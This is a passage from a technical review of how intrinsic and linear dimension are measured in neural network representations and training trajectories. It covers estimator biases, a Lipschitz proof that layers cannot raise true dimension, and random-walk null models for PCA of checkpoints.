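The pretrained version learned faster and forecast more accurately, despite ending with the higher effective rank. A low rank is therefore not a reliable sign of a good representation when networks start from different weights. The experiment shows that initialization affects how dimension changes, but only for one model and one collection of time series. It does not show that the difference in rank caused the difference in accuracy.

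Roger and colleagues also gave the pretrained version ordinary text during training. As the model specialized, it became worse at predicting this text, and the effective rank dropped from about 165 to 25.

### Low intrinsic dimension and high effective rank

*IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) uses minimum spanning trees to estimate the dimension of representations in image models that learn without labels. The study covered three training methods, VICReg, DINO and I-JEPA, and judged the representations by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on them at successive checkpoints. As accuracy rose, the estimated dimension fell, though the estimate was less informative in roughly the first ten epochs. Across 33 finished models, the rank correlation between dimension and accuracy was about −0.8. Models trained on both images and text fit the pattern least well.

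Mordacq and colleagues motivate the approach with a bound on the error of a network that fits its training data perfectly. The bound is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the representation. With a million examples, this factor is 0.25 for d = 10 and 0.50 for d = 20. They acknowledge that a bound does not determine the actual error, so two models with the same dimension can perform differently.

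They also chose among models trained with different settings by picking the one with the lowest estimated dimension. Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, which instead picks the model with the highest effective rank. Both rules chose fairly accurate models.

| Training method | Range of ImageNet accuracy | Chosen by lowest ID | Chosen by highest RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 37.5–69.1% | 65.5% | 69.1% |
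| DINO | 48.4–69.1% | 65.5% | 63.6% |
| I-JEPA | 49.0–66.5% | 66.4% | 61.9% |

The two rules are compatible because a representation can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear dimension, like the curve in the first section, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a linear dimension of 20. VICReg directly encourages a high effective rank, which makes RankMe's success with it less surprising.

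### Is there a consistent direction of change?

The two kinds of measure can also rise together. *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026) reports that both the TwoNN estimate and the effective rank rose rapidly as a transformer trained, then levelled off. Dimension does not consistently rise or fall across studies, even those that use similar measures.

| Study | Setting | Measure | Change during training |
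|---|---|---|---|
| *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* | ResNet152, later layers | TwoNN and GRIDE | Up, then down |
| Ma and colleagues | Classifiers with noisy labels | LID | Down, then up |
| Lee and colleagues | Pythia pretraining | TwoNN | Sharply down, then layers diverge |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Emotion recognition | Local TwoNN | Down, then up |
| Ruppik and colleagues | Addition, runs that grokked | Local TwoNN | Up, then down |
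| Mordacq and colleagues | Image models without labels | Spanning tree | Down after early training |
| *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* | Transformer | TwoNN and effective rank | Up, then level |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo-2 and Pythia pretraining | RankMe | Down, up, then down |
| Roger and colleagues | Time series, random weights | Effective rank | Sharply down |

Late in training, nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension tend to fall while a network is learning to generalize and rise while it is memorizing. Experiments on noisy labels, emotion recognition and grokking fit this pattern. Effective rank does not, since it grew during the entropy-seeking phase while SciQ accuracy improved.

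Early changes are harder to interpret because some of them may not depend on the task. *Invariance before structure* (2026) describes a 500-unit network that learned to predict the next step of a sequence. A measure of compression in its internal states fell to its minimum by about epoch 10, then rose for the rest of training. Matched control networks that did not learn the task showed the same early fall but not the later rise.

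Most intervention experiments change the labels, text, starting weights or training target and measure the effect on dimension. They identify some of the causes of dimension but leave open whether it affects performance. Mordacq and colleagues propose adding an estimate of intrinsic dimension to the training objective. This would test the effect on performance more directly, provided the added term did not also improve the network in some other way.

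## Do the estimates track the true dimension of a representation?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that a higher estimate from the usual nearest-neighbour estimators (TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and GRIDE) does not mean that a representation has more dimensions. Researchers usually assume that it does when they interpret the layer profiles and training curves in the last two sections. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the layers of standard networks cannot raise the true dimension of the data, yet the estimates rise over the early layers of nearly every network that researchers have measured.

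### Why layers cannot add dimensions

The proof depends on a limit to how far a layer can stretch its input. A function is Lipschitz if, for some fixed number L, it maps any two points a distance r apart to points at most Lr apart. For example, a layer that doubles every activation has L = 2.

Let the inputs to a layer follow the distribution μ and its outputs the distribution ν. Take an input x with output y = f(x), and draw a small ball of radius ρ around x. Every input in this ball has an output within Lρ of y, so the ball of radius Lρ around y contains at least as much probability mass:

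ν(B(y, Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ))

Now take logarithms and divide both sides by log(Lρ). This is negative when ρ is small, so the inequality reverses:

log ν(B(y, Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log L + log ρ)

As ρ shrinks to zero, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the constant log L becomes negligible. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension at y and the right side the pointwise dimension at x, so the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. The argument works at each point separately, so it also covers data on several manifolds of different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer give a similar proof for the Hausdorff dimension.

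A continuous map can raise the dimension if no fixed L limits how much it stretches very short distances. The Hilbert curve, for example, maps a line segment onto a whole square, raising the dimension from 1 to 2.

Linear and convolutional layers, ReLU, softmax, pooling, residual additions and normalization are all Lipschitz. Any chain of them is also Lipschitz, because the stretch factors multiply. Standard self-attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens exchange information, is an exception because it weights tokens by the dot products of their vectors, and it can stretch distances by an amount that grows without limit as the vectors get longer. It is still Lipschitz on any bounded set of vectors, so the theorem holds for transformers whose activations stay bounded.

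Schulte and Rügamer also list discontinuous operations as exceptions, including top-k gating, which sends each input through only some parts of a network. These operations probably make little difference. Top-k gating divides the inputs into a finite number of regions, and if the network is Lipschitz on each region, the output is a finite union of sets whose dimensions are no higher than that of the inputs.

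The theorem does not apply to linear dimension. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) illustrates this with three points that lie on a line before ReLU but not after it. For instance, ReLU maps (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). It turns the whole line into an L-shape, which still has intrinsic dimension 1 but spans two linear dimensions. The theory therefore allows the participation ratio or effective rank to rise, but not the intrinsic dimension.

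### What follows from the contradiction

Researchers already knew that the estimators are biased in high dimensions, and many treat high estimates as lower bounds. Comparisons between layers would still be meaningful if the estimates were too low by a consistent amount. But Schulte and Rügamer point out that a consistent bias cannot make the estimates rise between layers when the true dimension never increases. Measuring each image category separately did not remove the rise, so a mixture of categories with different dimensions cannot explain it. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not indicate the true dimension at all.

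This conclusion is well supported for the early layers. If the estimates of 100 to 120 at the peak of the VGG and ResNet profiles are lower bounds, the input images must have at least that many dimensions, but TwoNN gave much lower values for them.

The theorem is less decisive for the later layers, where the estimates fall, because the true dimension could fall there too, though it might not. A map whose inverse is also Lipschitz preserves dimension exactly, so if each layer shrank the irrelevant variation without completely erasing it, every layer would have the same dimension as the input. Schulte and Rügamer note that most networks are not guaranteed to have such an inverse. Still, the true dimension could be nearly constant across the layers of a real network, and we would then learn very little from it about what the layers do.

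### Text inputs have dimension zero

For language models, the true profile is flat, with dimension zero at every layer. A model has a finite vocabulary, so the set of all finite prompts is countable, meaning its members can be listed in a sequence. Each prompt produces one vector at each position in each layer, so the set of vectors a layer can produce is also countable, and every countable set has Hausdorff dimension zero.

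The pointwise dimension is also zero. If a vector y occurs with probability c > 0, every ball around y has mass at least c, however small its radius r. As r goes to zero, log r goes to minus infinity while log c stays fixed, so the ratio log c / log r goes to zero. This argument doesn't need the Lipschitz condition, so it also covers self-attention and discontinuous layers.

Schulte and Rügamer do not extend the result to images. They argue that the light reaching a camera varies continuously and pixels merely record it with limited precision, whereas words are discrete. This is a reasonable view of the scene, but the network receives only the pixels. There are finitely many possible photographs of a fixed size with 256 brightness levels, so by the same mathematics, the representations of digital images also have dimension zero.

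The zero result is correct but is little help in deciding what an estimator should return. If we draw 1,000 random points in a unit square and round each coordinate to ten decimal places, the points lie on a finite grid, which has dimension zero. Typical neighbours are about 0.016 apart, more than a hundred million times the grid spacing, so TwoNN still returns about 2, which most people would consider the more useful answer.

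### What drives the estimates up

Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what the estimates do depend on. They recorded the last token's vector in every layer and applied GRIDE at six neighbourhood scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th.

In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts. Suppose a point's 32nd and 64th neighbours are 10 and 11 units away. The ratio is 1.1, and the estimate is roughly ln 2 / ln 1.1, or 7.3. If the next layer adds 10 units to both distances, the ratio falls to 21/20 and the estimate rises to 14.2. In later layers, farther neighbours moved away slightly faster than nearer ones, so the ratios grew and the estimates fell.

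Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of this expansion and found that the vectors grew longer with depth, in much the same pattern as the neighbour distances. The average cosine similarity between vectors stayed almost constant across layers, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. The number of units could not be the cause, since each of these models has 4,096 in every layer.

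Growing lengths cannot be the whole explanation, however. If a layer doubled every vector, the two neighbours would be 20 and 22 units away and the estimate would still be 7.3. In the convolutional networks that Schulte and Rügamer tested, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth, yet the estimates still rose. The estimate rises when the distances become more equal. This happens when a layer adds independent variation in many new directions, which adds a similar amount to every squared distance. For example, adding 300 to the squared distances of 100 and 121 gives distances of 20 and about 20.5, and an estimate of about 27.

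New variation in many directions should also spread the variance more evenly. Schulte and Rügamer measured this with the von Neumann entropy, the logarithm of the effective rank computed from eigenvalues. Across the layers of the three language models, the entropy rose and fell very similarly to the GRIDE estimates. They found the same resemblance in convolutional networks and vision transformers, and suggest reading the usual profiles as showing how variance is distributed over linear directions.

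Spectral entropy and the nearest-neighbour estimate measure different things, though. Ansuini and colleagues matched Gaussian points to the last hidden layer of VGG-16. These points had the same spectral entropy as the real representations, but their TwoNN estimate was about a hundred times higher. Lee and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a sentence raised a PCA-based dimension but lowered the TwoNN estimate. Schulte and Rügamer's curves are good evidence that the same changes between layers often affect both measures, but they do not show that the nearest-neighbour estimate is redundant.

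### A squeezed plane

The section on layers described a long, thin strip that looks one-dimensional until a layer reshapes it into a square. A more extreme strip shows why the theorem does not rule this out. If 1,000 random points from a unit square are squeezed into a strip 1 unit long and 0.000001 wide, consecutive points are about 0.001 apart along the strip, much farther than the strip is wide, so TwoNN returns about 1. A layer that multiplies the second coordinate by a million restores the square and raises the estimate to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 throughout.

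The layer is Lipschitz, with L equal to one million, so the theorem applies. At the distances in the sample, its inequality requires only that the outputs of all points within 0.001 of x lie within 1,000 units of y. Any points in the square meet this condition, because the square is less than 1.5 units across. The inequality therefore restricts the result only at distances far below the sample spacing. To find the second dimension before the layer stretches it, TwoNN would need well over a million points.

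One possible answer to Schulte and Rügamer is to define dimension at a particular radius r, as the slope of log μ(B(x, r)) against log r, instead of taking the limit at radius zero. The strip then has dimension 1 at a radius of 0.001 and dimension 2 at a radius of 0.0000001. The theorem allows this finite-scale dimension to rise between layers, and nearest-neighbour methods estimate it reasonably well when the sample is adequate. Some researchers had a similar idea in mind from the start; Ansuini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the intrinsic dimension of real data always depends on the scale of distances.

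The finite-scale dimension can be informative even when the true dimension is zero. The synthetic inputs in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* are strings of discrete symbols, so there are only finitely many of them, and the true dimension of their representations is zero. The researchers estimated dimension from how quickly the average nearest-neighbour distance shrank as they added inputs. The estimate fell steadily across the layers, as the researchers expected of a network that gradually discards irrelevant differences between strings.

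On this reading, however, the estimate is no longer the number of variables needed to describe the data, since the strip needs two coordinates whatever its width. Ansuini and colleagues expected an output dimension of at least about ten for 1,000 image categories, because d binary variables can distinguish at most 2ᵈ categories. This is sensible if each dimension takes only two values, but a single continuous coordinate could place all 1,000 categories at different points along a line.

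A rise in the estimate also does not show whether a layer has revealed something useful. If the strip's second coordinate were pure noise, stretching it would still raise the estimate from 1 to 2. Because the estimate depends on the radius, two layers are comparable only if we have a reason to compare them at the radii where their neighbours lie. Using the same number of neighbours in both layers does not guarantee that they are comparable.

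### How many different words are in the sample?

The scale of a neighbourhood also depends on how the researcher assembled the data. When Osman and colleagues compared nouns and prepositions, the order reversed once each group had 25 words, because passages that end in the same word form clusters. Counting the passages for each word shows when an estimator begins to include points from outside a cluster.

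Suppose that the sample has N passages and n different final words, each of which ends m = N/n passages. A passage has at most m − 1 neighbours that end in the same word. GRIDE compares the distances to neighbours number k/2 and k, which gives three cases:

- If k is less than m, both neighbours can share the passage's final word, and the estimate describes how context changes the vector for that word.
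- If m is at most k but greater than k/2, the nearer neighbour can share the word but the farther one cannot, so the estimate mixes two kinds of distance.
- If m is at most k/2, both neighbours must end in other words, and the estimate describes how the vectors for different words spread out.

The change therefore begins at n = N/k and ends at n = 2N/k, which are about 78 and 156 words when N = 10,000 and k = 128. The fraction of the 128 neighbours that end in a different word must be at least 1 − (m − 1)/k, or at least zero if that value is negative.

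| Different nouns | Passages per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Least share with another noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | Can share the noun | Can share the noun | 0% |
| 50 | 200 | Can share the noun | Can share the noun | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | Can share the noun | Must differ | 23% |
| 250 | 40 | Must differ | Must differ | 70% |
| 2,500 | 4 | Must differ | Must differ | 98% |

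In the original comparison, each noun had fewer than four passages on average, while each preposition had about 233. At k = 128, the noun estimate therefore described differences between nouns, while the preposition estimate mostly described differences between uses of the same preposition. With the vocabularies matched at 25 words, both estimates mostly described differences between uses of the same word. The reversal therefore shows that, by this measure, context changes the vectors of prepositions more than those of nouns. It does not show which class has the higher dimension when the neighbourhoods extend across many words.

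Using more words can raise or lower the estimate. In the first case, samples with fewer nouns had higher estimates, perhaps because each noun's cluster contained more passages and so covered more of the noun's possible contexts. In the third case, samples with more nouns had higher estimates, although the increase levelled off once nearly all the neighbours ended in other words.

The evidence for this explanation is strong. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, without fitting any parameters, the curves for all six values of k, from 16 to 512, nearly coincided and rose where k/m reached 1. The transition occurred at the predicted point in eight models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, with the Levina–Bickel estimator in place of GRIDE, and with a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words.

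In these results, the peak in the middle layers appeared whether the neighbourhoods stayed within one word's cluster or extended far beyond it, so vocabulary probably does not cause it. Samples at the transition had a second, sharper peak in the last layers, where clusters of the same word begin to mix. Osman and colleagues consider this second peak an artefact, but they did not test whether the same effect explains the late peaks that Cheng and colleagues found in ordinary text.

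The same problem could arise in any data with groups of similar items, such as several frames from one video or many documents on one technical subject. It would be harder to predict there because the groups have no exact boundaries, so a researcher could not count them exactly.

### Changing the coordinates but not the function

A finite-scale dimension estimate depends on distances between activations, so it can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a million and divide its outgoing weights by a million, its activation becomes a million times larger, but the next layer receives the same signal and the network's outputs do not change. If two such units hold the coordinates of the squeezed strip, rescaling the unit that holds the narrow coordinate turns the strip into the square and raises the TwoNN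 estimate from about 1 to about 2.

The true dimension would be 2 in both networks, because the rescaling and its inverse are Lipschitz. Researchers cannot observe this coordinate-independent dimension in a finite sample, and the quantity they can measure instead depends on the coordinates. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a millionfold rescaling, so the problem is probably much milder in practice than in this example.

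Some changes of coordinates affect only some measures. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, rotated the internal vectors of five small language models and adjusted the neighbouring weights to compensate. Rotation preserves all distances and all covariance eigenvalues, so it cannot change a nearest-neighbour estimate, a participation ratio or an effective rank. However, parallel analysis, described in the section on estimation, shuffles each coordinate separately and keeps the eigenvalues that exceed those of the shuffled data, so rotation can change the number of principal components it selects.

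If a cloud of points with total variance 1 lies on a line along the first axis of a 100-dimensional space, the other 99 coordinates are all zero. Shuffling the first coordinate only reorders the points, so the largest eigenvalue stays at 1. Because the observed eigenvalue does not exceed the shuffled one, the method keeps no components. If the cloud is rotated so that each coordinate has variance 0.01, shuffling the coordinates separately destroys the line and spreads the variance over many directions. With 1,000 points, the largest shuffled eigenvalue is then only about 0.02, well below the observed value of 1, so the method keeps one component.

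In the most direct experiment, where Karasan only centred the data, a rotation changed the selected number of components for 1,141 of 1,200 text passages. Random variation in the shuffling explains very little of this, because repeating the full procedure, which also standardizes each coordinate, with a new shuffle and no rotation changed the number for only 74 of 1,200 passages. Under the full procedure, rotation changed the number by a median of 2, and passages typically had just under 40 components. These changes still affected a later step that used the components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer. Across the comparisons, rotation changed a median of 26% of these decisions.

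Karasan also proved that the problem goes beyond shuffling. No method that generates comparison data from the representation alone can preserve the exact distribution of every coordinate, give consistent results under every rotation, and remove the correlations between coordinates. Gaussian noise with the same total variance, spread equally in all directions, is a simple choice that gives up the exact distributions but keeps the consistency.

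### Do token embeddings lie on a manifold?

So far the question has been whether the estimators find the dimension of a manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether token embeddings lie on a manifold at all. Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to the tokens in its vocabulary before any layer processes them.

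For each token, Robinson and colleagues counted how many other tokens lay within a radius r and plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a manifold that does not bend too sharply, the slope equals the dimension and stays constant as the radius grows. They also allowed for a more general structure, a fibre bundle, whose slope may decrease as the radius grows. For example, the squeezed strip has a slope of 2 at radii smaller than its width and 1 at larger radii. An increase in the slope would be inconsistent with both structures.

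| Model | Tokens | Tokens where the test rejected a manifold | Median dimension, smaller radius | Median dimension, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 108 | 5 |

The test also rejected the fibre bundle hypothesis at a few tokens in every model except Pythia. Many of these tokens begin a word or are word fragments. Some are words with more than one role, such as "affect" and "monitor", which suggests that multiple meanings may create irregular points.

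The number of rejections is weak evidence on its own, because testing 50,257 tokens separately at a threshold of 0.001, the level Robinson and colleagues report, would produce about 50 rejections by chance. The smallest p-values are more convincing. They are below one in a million for all four models, and Robinson and colleagues state that they account for the number of tests. So at least some tokens in each model seem to violate the assumptions, but the list of irregular tokens may include many that do not.

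A rejection could also mean that the tokens lie on a manifold with very high curvature. The test is valid only at radii below the manifold's reach, which is small when a surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself. Robinson and colleagues chose their maximum radius by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than that radius, the test could reject even though the tokens lie on a manifold. They acknowledge this, and note that a surface with such high curvature would be of little practical use as a model of the data.

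The last two columns of the table may matter more for dimension estimates than the rejections do. In GPT-2, the median estimate falls from 389 to 14 as the radius grows, and at the smaller radius the estimates for the middle half of the tokens range from 20 to 531. No single number can summarize such a set, even approximately. The value of 4,096 for Llemma equals the number of coordinates, so it probably reflects a ceiling on the estimates.

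This result must also be reconciled with the proof that token embeddings have dimension zero. Robinson and colleagues treat the tokens as a sample from an underlying space, but the vocabulary is complete, so nobody can draw more tokens to see that space in finer detail. Their test is best understood as showing that the tokens are not arranged like a sample from a smooth, gently curved surface.

Robinson and colleagues also prove that irregularities in the embeddings generally carry through to the model's output if the dimension and the lengths of the prompt and response meet certain conditions. They predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable responses, but leave testing this to future work.

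### Which controls would help?

Simulations with known dimensions, recommended earlier, are a stronger control if researchers decide in advance how much error to accept. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes such a test on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in 32 coordinates, with 500 points and a little noise to match the network's activations. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, returning 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. The average error exceeded the preset limit of 50%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from their dimension estimates.

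Noise alone could explain the worst case. When 500 points are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, adjacent points are about 0.013 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each of the 32 coordinates typically separates two points by 0.4, about thirty times that spacing. The noise then almost entirely determines which points are nearest neighbours.

A study should also report the distances over which an estimate is stable, because even a large change in sample size may test only a narrow range of them. Ansuini and colleagues reduced a sample from 1,440 images to 90 and found stable estimates. But neighbour distances grow in proportion to N^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions this sixteenfold reduction makes them only 32% longer. Covering a tenfold range of distances would require ten billion times as much data. Moving from the second neighbour to the 64th increases the distance by only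 about 41%. Scans of this kind are still worth running because they take little computation. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* reports that a scan with GRIDE takes about half the computation of one with TwoNN.

To compare groups of texts, Osman and colleagues recommend checking where each group falls relative to N/k and measuring how many of each point's neighbours share its final word. The second check is necessary because words cluster less tightly in some layers. In the late layers of Qwen3-8B, the share of same-word neighbours fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied samples, even when there were enough passages ending in the same word to fill the neighbourhood.

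Researchers can test whether an estimate reflects more than the spread of variance by repeating it on Gaussian points with the same covariance. If the two profiles have the same shape, the simpler explanation, that the estimate follows the covariance spectrum, is enough. Comparing spectra across conditions requires the same number of inputs in each condition or, when the measure is the participation ratio, the correction by Chun and colleagues.

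We can also easily test whether the result depends on the choice of coordinates. In a ReLU layer, we can multiply each unit's activations by a random factor between, say, one half and two, and see whether the peak stays in the same place. The next layer's weights could undo this rescaling, so a peak that moves is not a property of the function the network computes. In transformers, a more natural test is to measure the vectors before and after normalization, which rescales each vector separately and so changes which points are neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer left the last layer out of most of their plots because the final normalization altered its vectors so drastically.

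They also propose, as a minimum requirement for new estimators, that the estimates should not increase from layer to layer. This is a fair test of a method meant to recover the true dimension, but not a sufficient one, since an estimator that always returned the same number would pass. It is the wrong test for a finite-scale dimension, which should rise when a layer turns the squeezed strip back into a square.

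## How many directions does a weight trajectory occupy?

Because successive checkpoints are not independent samples, researchers usually study weight trajectories with PCA instead of nearest-neighbour estimators. The first few components typically hold most of the variance, even in networks with millions of weights. But PCA gives very similar results for a random walk, so a large share of variance in one or two components is weak evidence that training moves the weights in only a few directions.

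### PCA on saved checkpoints

To apply PCA to a trajectory, we save T checkpoints and treat each one as a vector of D weights. Once we subtract their average, these vectors span at most T − 1 directions. Fifty checkpoints therefore occupy at most 49 directions, however many weights the network has, so it means little to say that a trajectory has far fewer dimensions than the network has weights.

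The D × D covariance matrix is usually too large to compute. The T × T matrix of dot products between the centred checkpoints has the same nonzero eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors show how each component's coordinate changes over training.

Researchers first applied PCA to weight trajectories to visualize training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, credit Eliana Lorch with proposing the method in 2016. Hao Li, Tom Goldstein and colleagues explored it further in 2018 and noted that the first two components captured most of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then worked out what these plots would look like if the weights moved at random.

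### The random-walk null model

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus an independent random step with mean zero. When the number of dimensions D is much larger than the number of steps T, any two steps are almost perpendicular. A walk of 1,000 steps therefore moves in 1,000 different directions, none of them favoured, yet PCA makes it look almost two-dimensional.

Suppose every step has length 1 and the walk starts at zero. The dot product of the positions at steps s and t is then the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of s and t. The inverse of this T × T matrix is, apart from one corner, a simple matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it. Multiplying that inverse by the wave cos(πkt/T) gives

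2 cos(πkt/T) − cos(πk(t−1)/T) − cos(πk(t+1)/T) = 2[1 − cos(πk/T)] cos(πkt/T)

The result is the same wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector when T is large. The constant is then close to (πk/T)². Waves with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on average to zero over the run, so centring does not affect them. The eigenvalues of the original matrix are the reciprocals:

λₖ ≈ T² / (π²k²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to π²/6, so component k accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component accounts for 61%, the first two for 76%, and the first twelve for about 95%. The participation ratio is (π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 2.5 and the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, is about 5.1, and neither grows with the length of the walk.

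The coordinates along the components are cosine waves with amplitudes proportional to 1/k. Plotting one against another gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that oscillates at different frequencies in two directions. For the first two components, the curve is a parabola because cos 2a = 2 cos² a − 1. A plot in which the network seems to move in one direction, slow down and turn smoothly may therefore show only accumulated noise.

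Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results closely matched these formulas. The formulas also hold when steps are more likely in some directions than others, as long as the noise covers many more directions than there are steps. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes no difference in a long enough walk.

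### A walk inside a bowl

Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient pulls the weights back. The simplest model of this is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

xₜ = (1 − α) xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ

where ξₜ is the random step and α is the strength of the pull. If the process starts at the minimum, it first spreads out like a random walk. After roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the noise, at a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)) step lengths from the minimum. With α = 0.01 this takes about 50 steps, and the distance is about 7. In a high-dimensional space the process then wanders around a sphere of that radius and practically never returns to the centre.

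On the sphere, the weights keep moving in new directions while the old ones fade, so the variance spreads over more and more components. With α = 0.01, the participation ratio after 10,000 steps is about 100, compared with 2.5 for a random walk of any length. A low linear dimension may therefore just mean that the weights have not settled. If the bowl is steep in some directions and flat in others, PCA mostly picks out the flat ones, where the weights are still spreading.

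### ResNet-50 and drift

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these models with ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions to make PCA feasible, and recorded every step in three stretches of 1,500, at the beginning, middle and end of training. The variances of the principal components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, especially at the end of training. They conclude that the trajectory resembles a random walk with a large drift, in which each step also includes a constant push in one direction.

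Drift can account for most of a trajectory's displacement even when it is a small part of each step. Suppose each step combines a random part of length 1 with a constant drift of length 0.1. The drift makes up about 1% of the step's squared length. Over 1,000 steps, the drift adds up to a distance of 100, while the random parts add up to only about √1,000, or 32. The drift then accounts for 91% of the squared displacement.

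Changes in step size can also raise the first component's share of the variance. Over all of training, the ResNet-50 plots looked like those of a random walk whose steps shrink exponentially. Even without drift, the first component of such a walk holds about 69% of the variance if the steps become negligible long before the run ends, compared with 61% if the step size is constant.

A summary with very few coordinates can be useful even if the path has many dimensions. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduced the training of a network with about 50,000 weights to one number per epoch, chosen to preserve the distances between checkpoints. From these numbers alone, they accurately estimated how quickly two networks that start almost identical diverge.

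### Centring changes the null

Some researchers measure displacement from the starting weights without centring, because centring removes part of any steady movement away from the start. Skipping centring also raises the first component's share for a random walk. The eigenvectors become the waves sin((k − ½)πt/T), the eigenvalues become T²/(π²(k − ½)²), and component k holds 8/(π²(2k − 1)²) of the total, so the first component holds 8/π², or 81%.

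Others also rescale every displacement to length 1 so that late checkpoints, which are farthest from the start, do not dominate. This gives a third set of values for the same random walk.

| Random walk in many dimensions | Centred | Uncentred | Uncentred, displacements rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 61% | 81% | 69% |
| Second component | 15% | 9% | 13% |
| Participation ratio | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

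A reported share of 75% is therefore above the null in one kind of analysis and below it in another.

### Grokking

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained small transformers on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. Four of the operations led to grokking, the delayed generalization described earlier. Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps and applied centred PCA to each attention matrix separately. In the runs that grokked, the first component accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance, and Xu describes these trajectories as essentially one-dimensional.

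The matching null is 61%, so the excess is 7 to 22 percentage points. Xu also reports that the shares were 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline, but the main text does not explain how that baseline was constructed. These z-scores measure how detectable the excess is, not how large it is. Each attention matrix has 16,384 weights, and for simple random walks in that many dimensions, the first component's share has a standard deviation of only about 0.3 percentage points. An excess of 7 points would then be more than 20 standard deviations, so Xu's baseline must have had a higher average or a wider spread than a simple random walk gives.

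The share's increase during training is better evidence of real structure, because the share for a random walk stays at 61% whatever its length.

However, the extra structure may simply come from weight decay. The runs that grokked used strong weight decay, which with Xu's settings multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, so only 5% of the starting weights would remain after 3,000 steps. Shrinking the starting weights moves the network along a straight line, which would raise the first component's share whether or not the network learned anything. The control runs without weight decay also had moderately high shares, but they lacked this straight-line movement and almost never grokked, so the comparison can't separate the effect of weight decay from that of grokking.

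An intervention gives more direct evidence against a one-dimensional account. From step 500, Xu weakened the part of the gradient that lay outside the leading principal components. Weakening it by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs, even though the network could still move in 16 directions. Grokking therefore required directions that contribute little variance. When Xu kept 16 random directions instead, removing the rest of the gradient also prevented grokking, but weakening it made little difference. The small effect of weakening is less informative than it looks, because almost all of the gradient lies outside 16 random directions. Weakening that part therefore rescales nearly the whole gradient, and the optimizer in these runs largely cancels such rescaling.

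*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) tests how much accuracy a grokked network keeps when its final weights are rebuilt from a few trajectory components. Across 15 combinations of model size and weight decay, two to six components restored 95% of the original accuracy. Some combinations needed more than 30 to restore 99%, particularly the largest model with low weight decay.

Testing a network with its weights restricted to a few principal components is more informative than measuring the share of variance those components explain, because it measures what the network can do. The test also needs a null model for comparison. The first five components of a random walk recover 89% of the squared distance between its average and final positions, so a network that tolerates small errors in its weights could perform well with five components even if its path had no special structure.

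### A "backbone" created by the optimizer?

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) studies a 51-million-weight transformer trained on short stories and a memory task. The optimizer was AdamW, which averages recent gradients, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients, and applies weight decay. Xu saved a checkpoint every 200 steps for 10,000 steps and applied uncentred PCA to the checkpoints' displacements from the initial weights. The first component, which Xu calls the backbone, accounted for 78% to 81% of the total squared displacement in every block of the network.

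A random walk gives 81%. When Xu rescaled the displacements to length 1 and analysed all the blocks together, the first two components held 71% and 12%, close to the 69% and 13% that a random walk gives. These shares therefore provide almost no evidence for a preferred direction.

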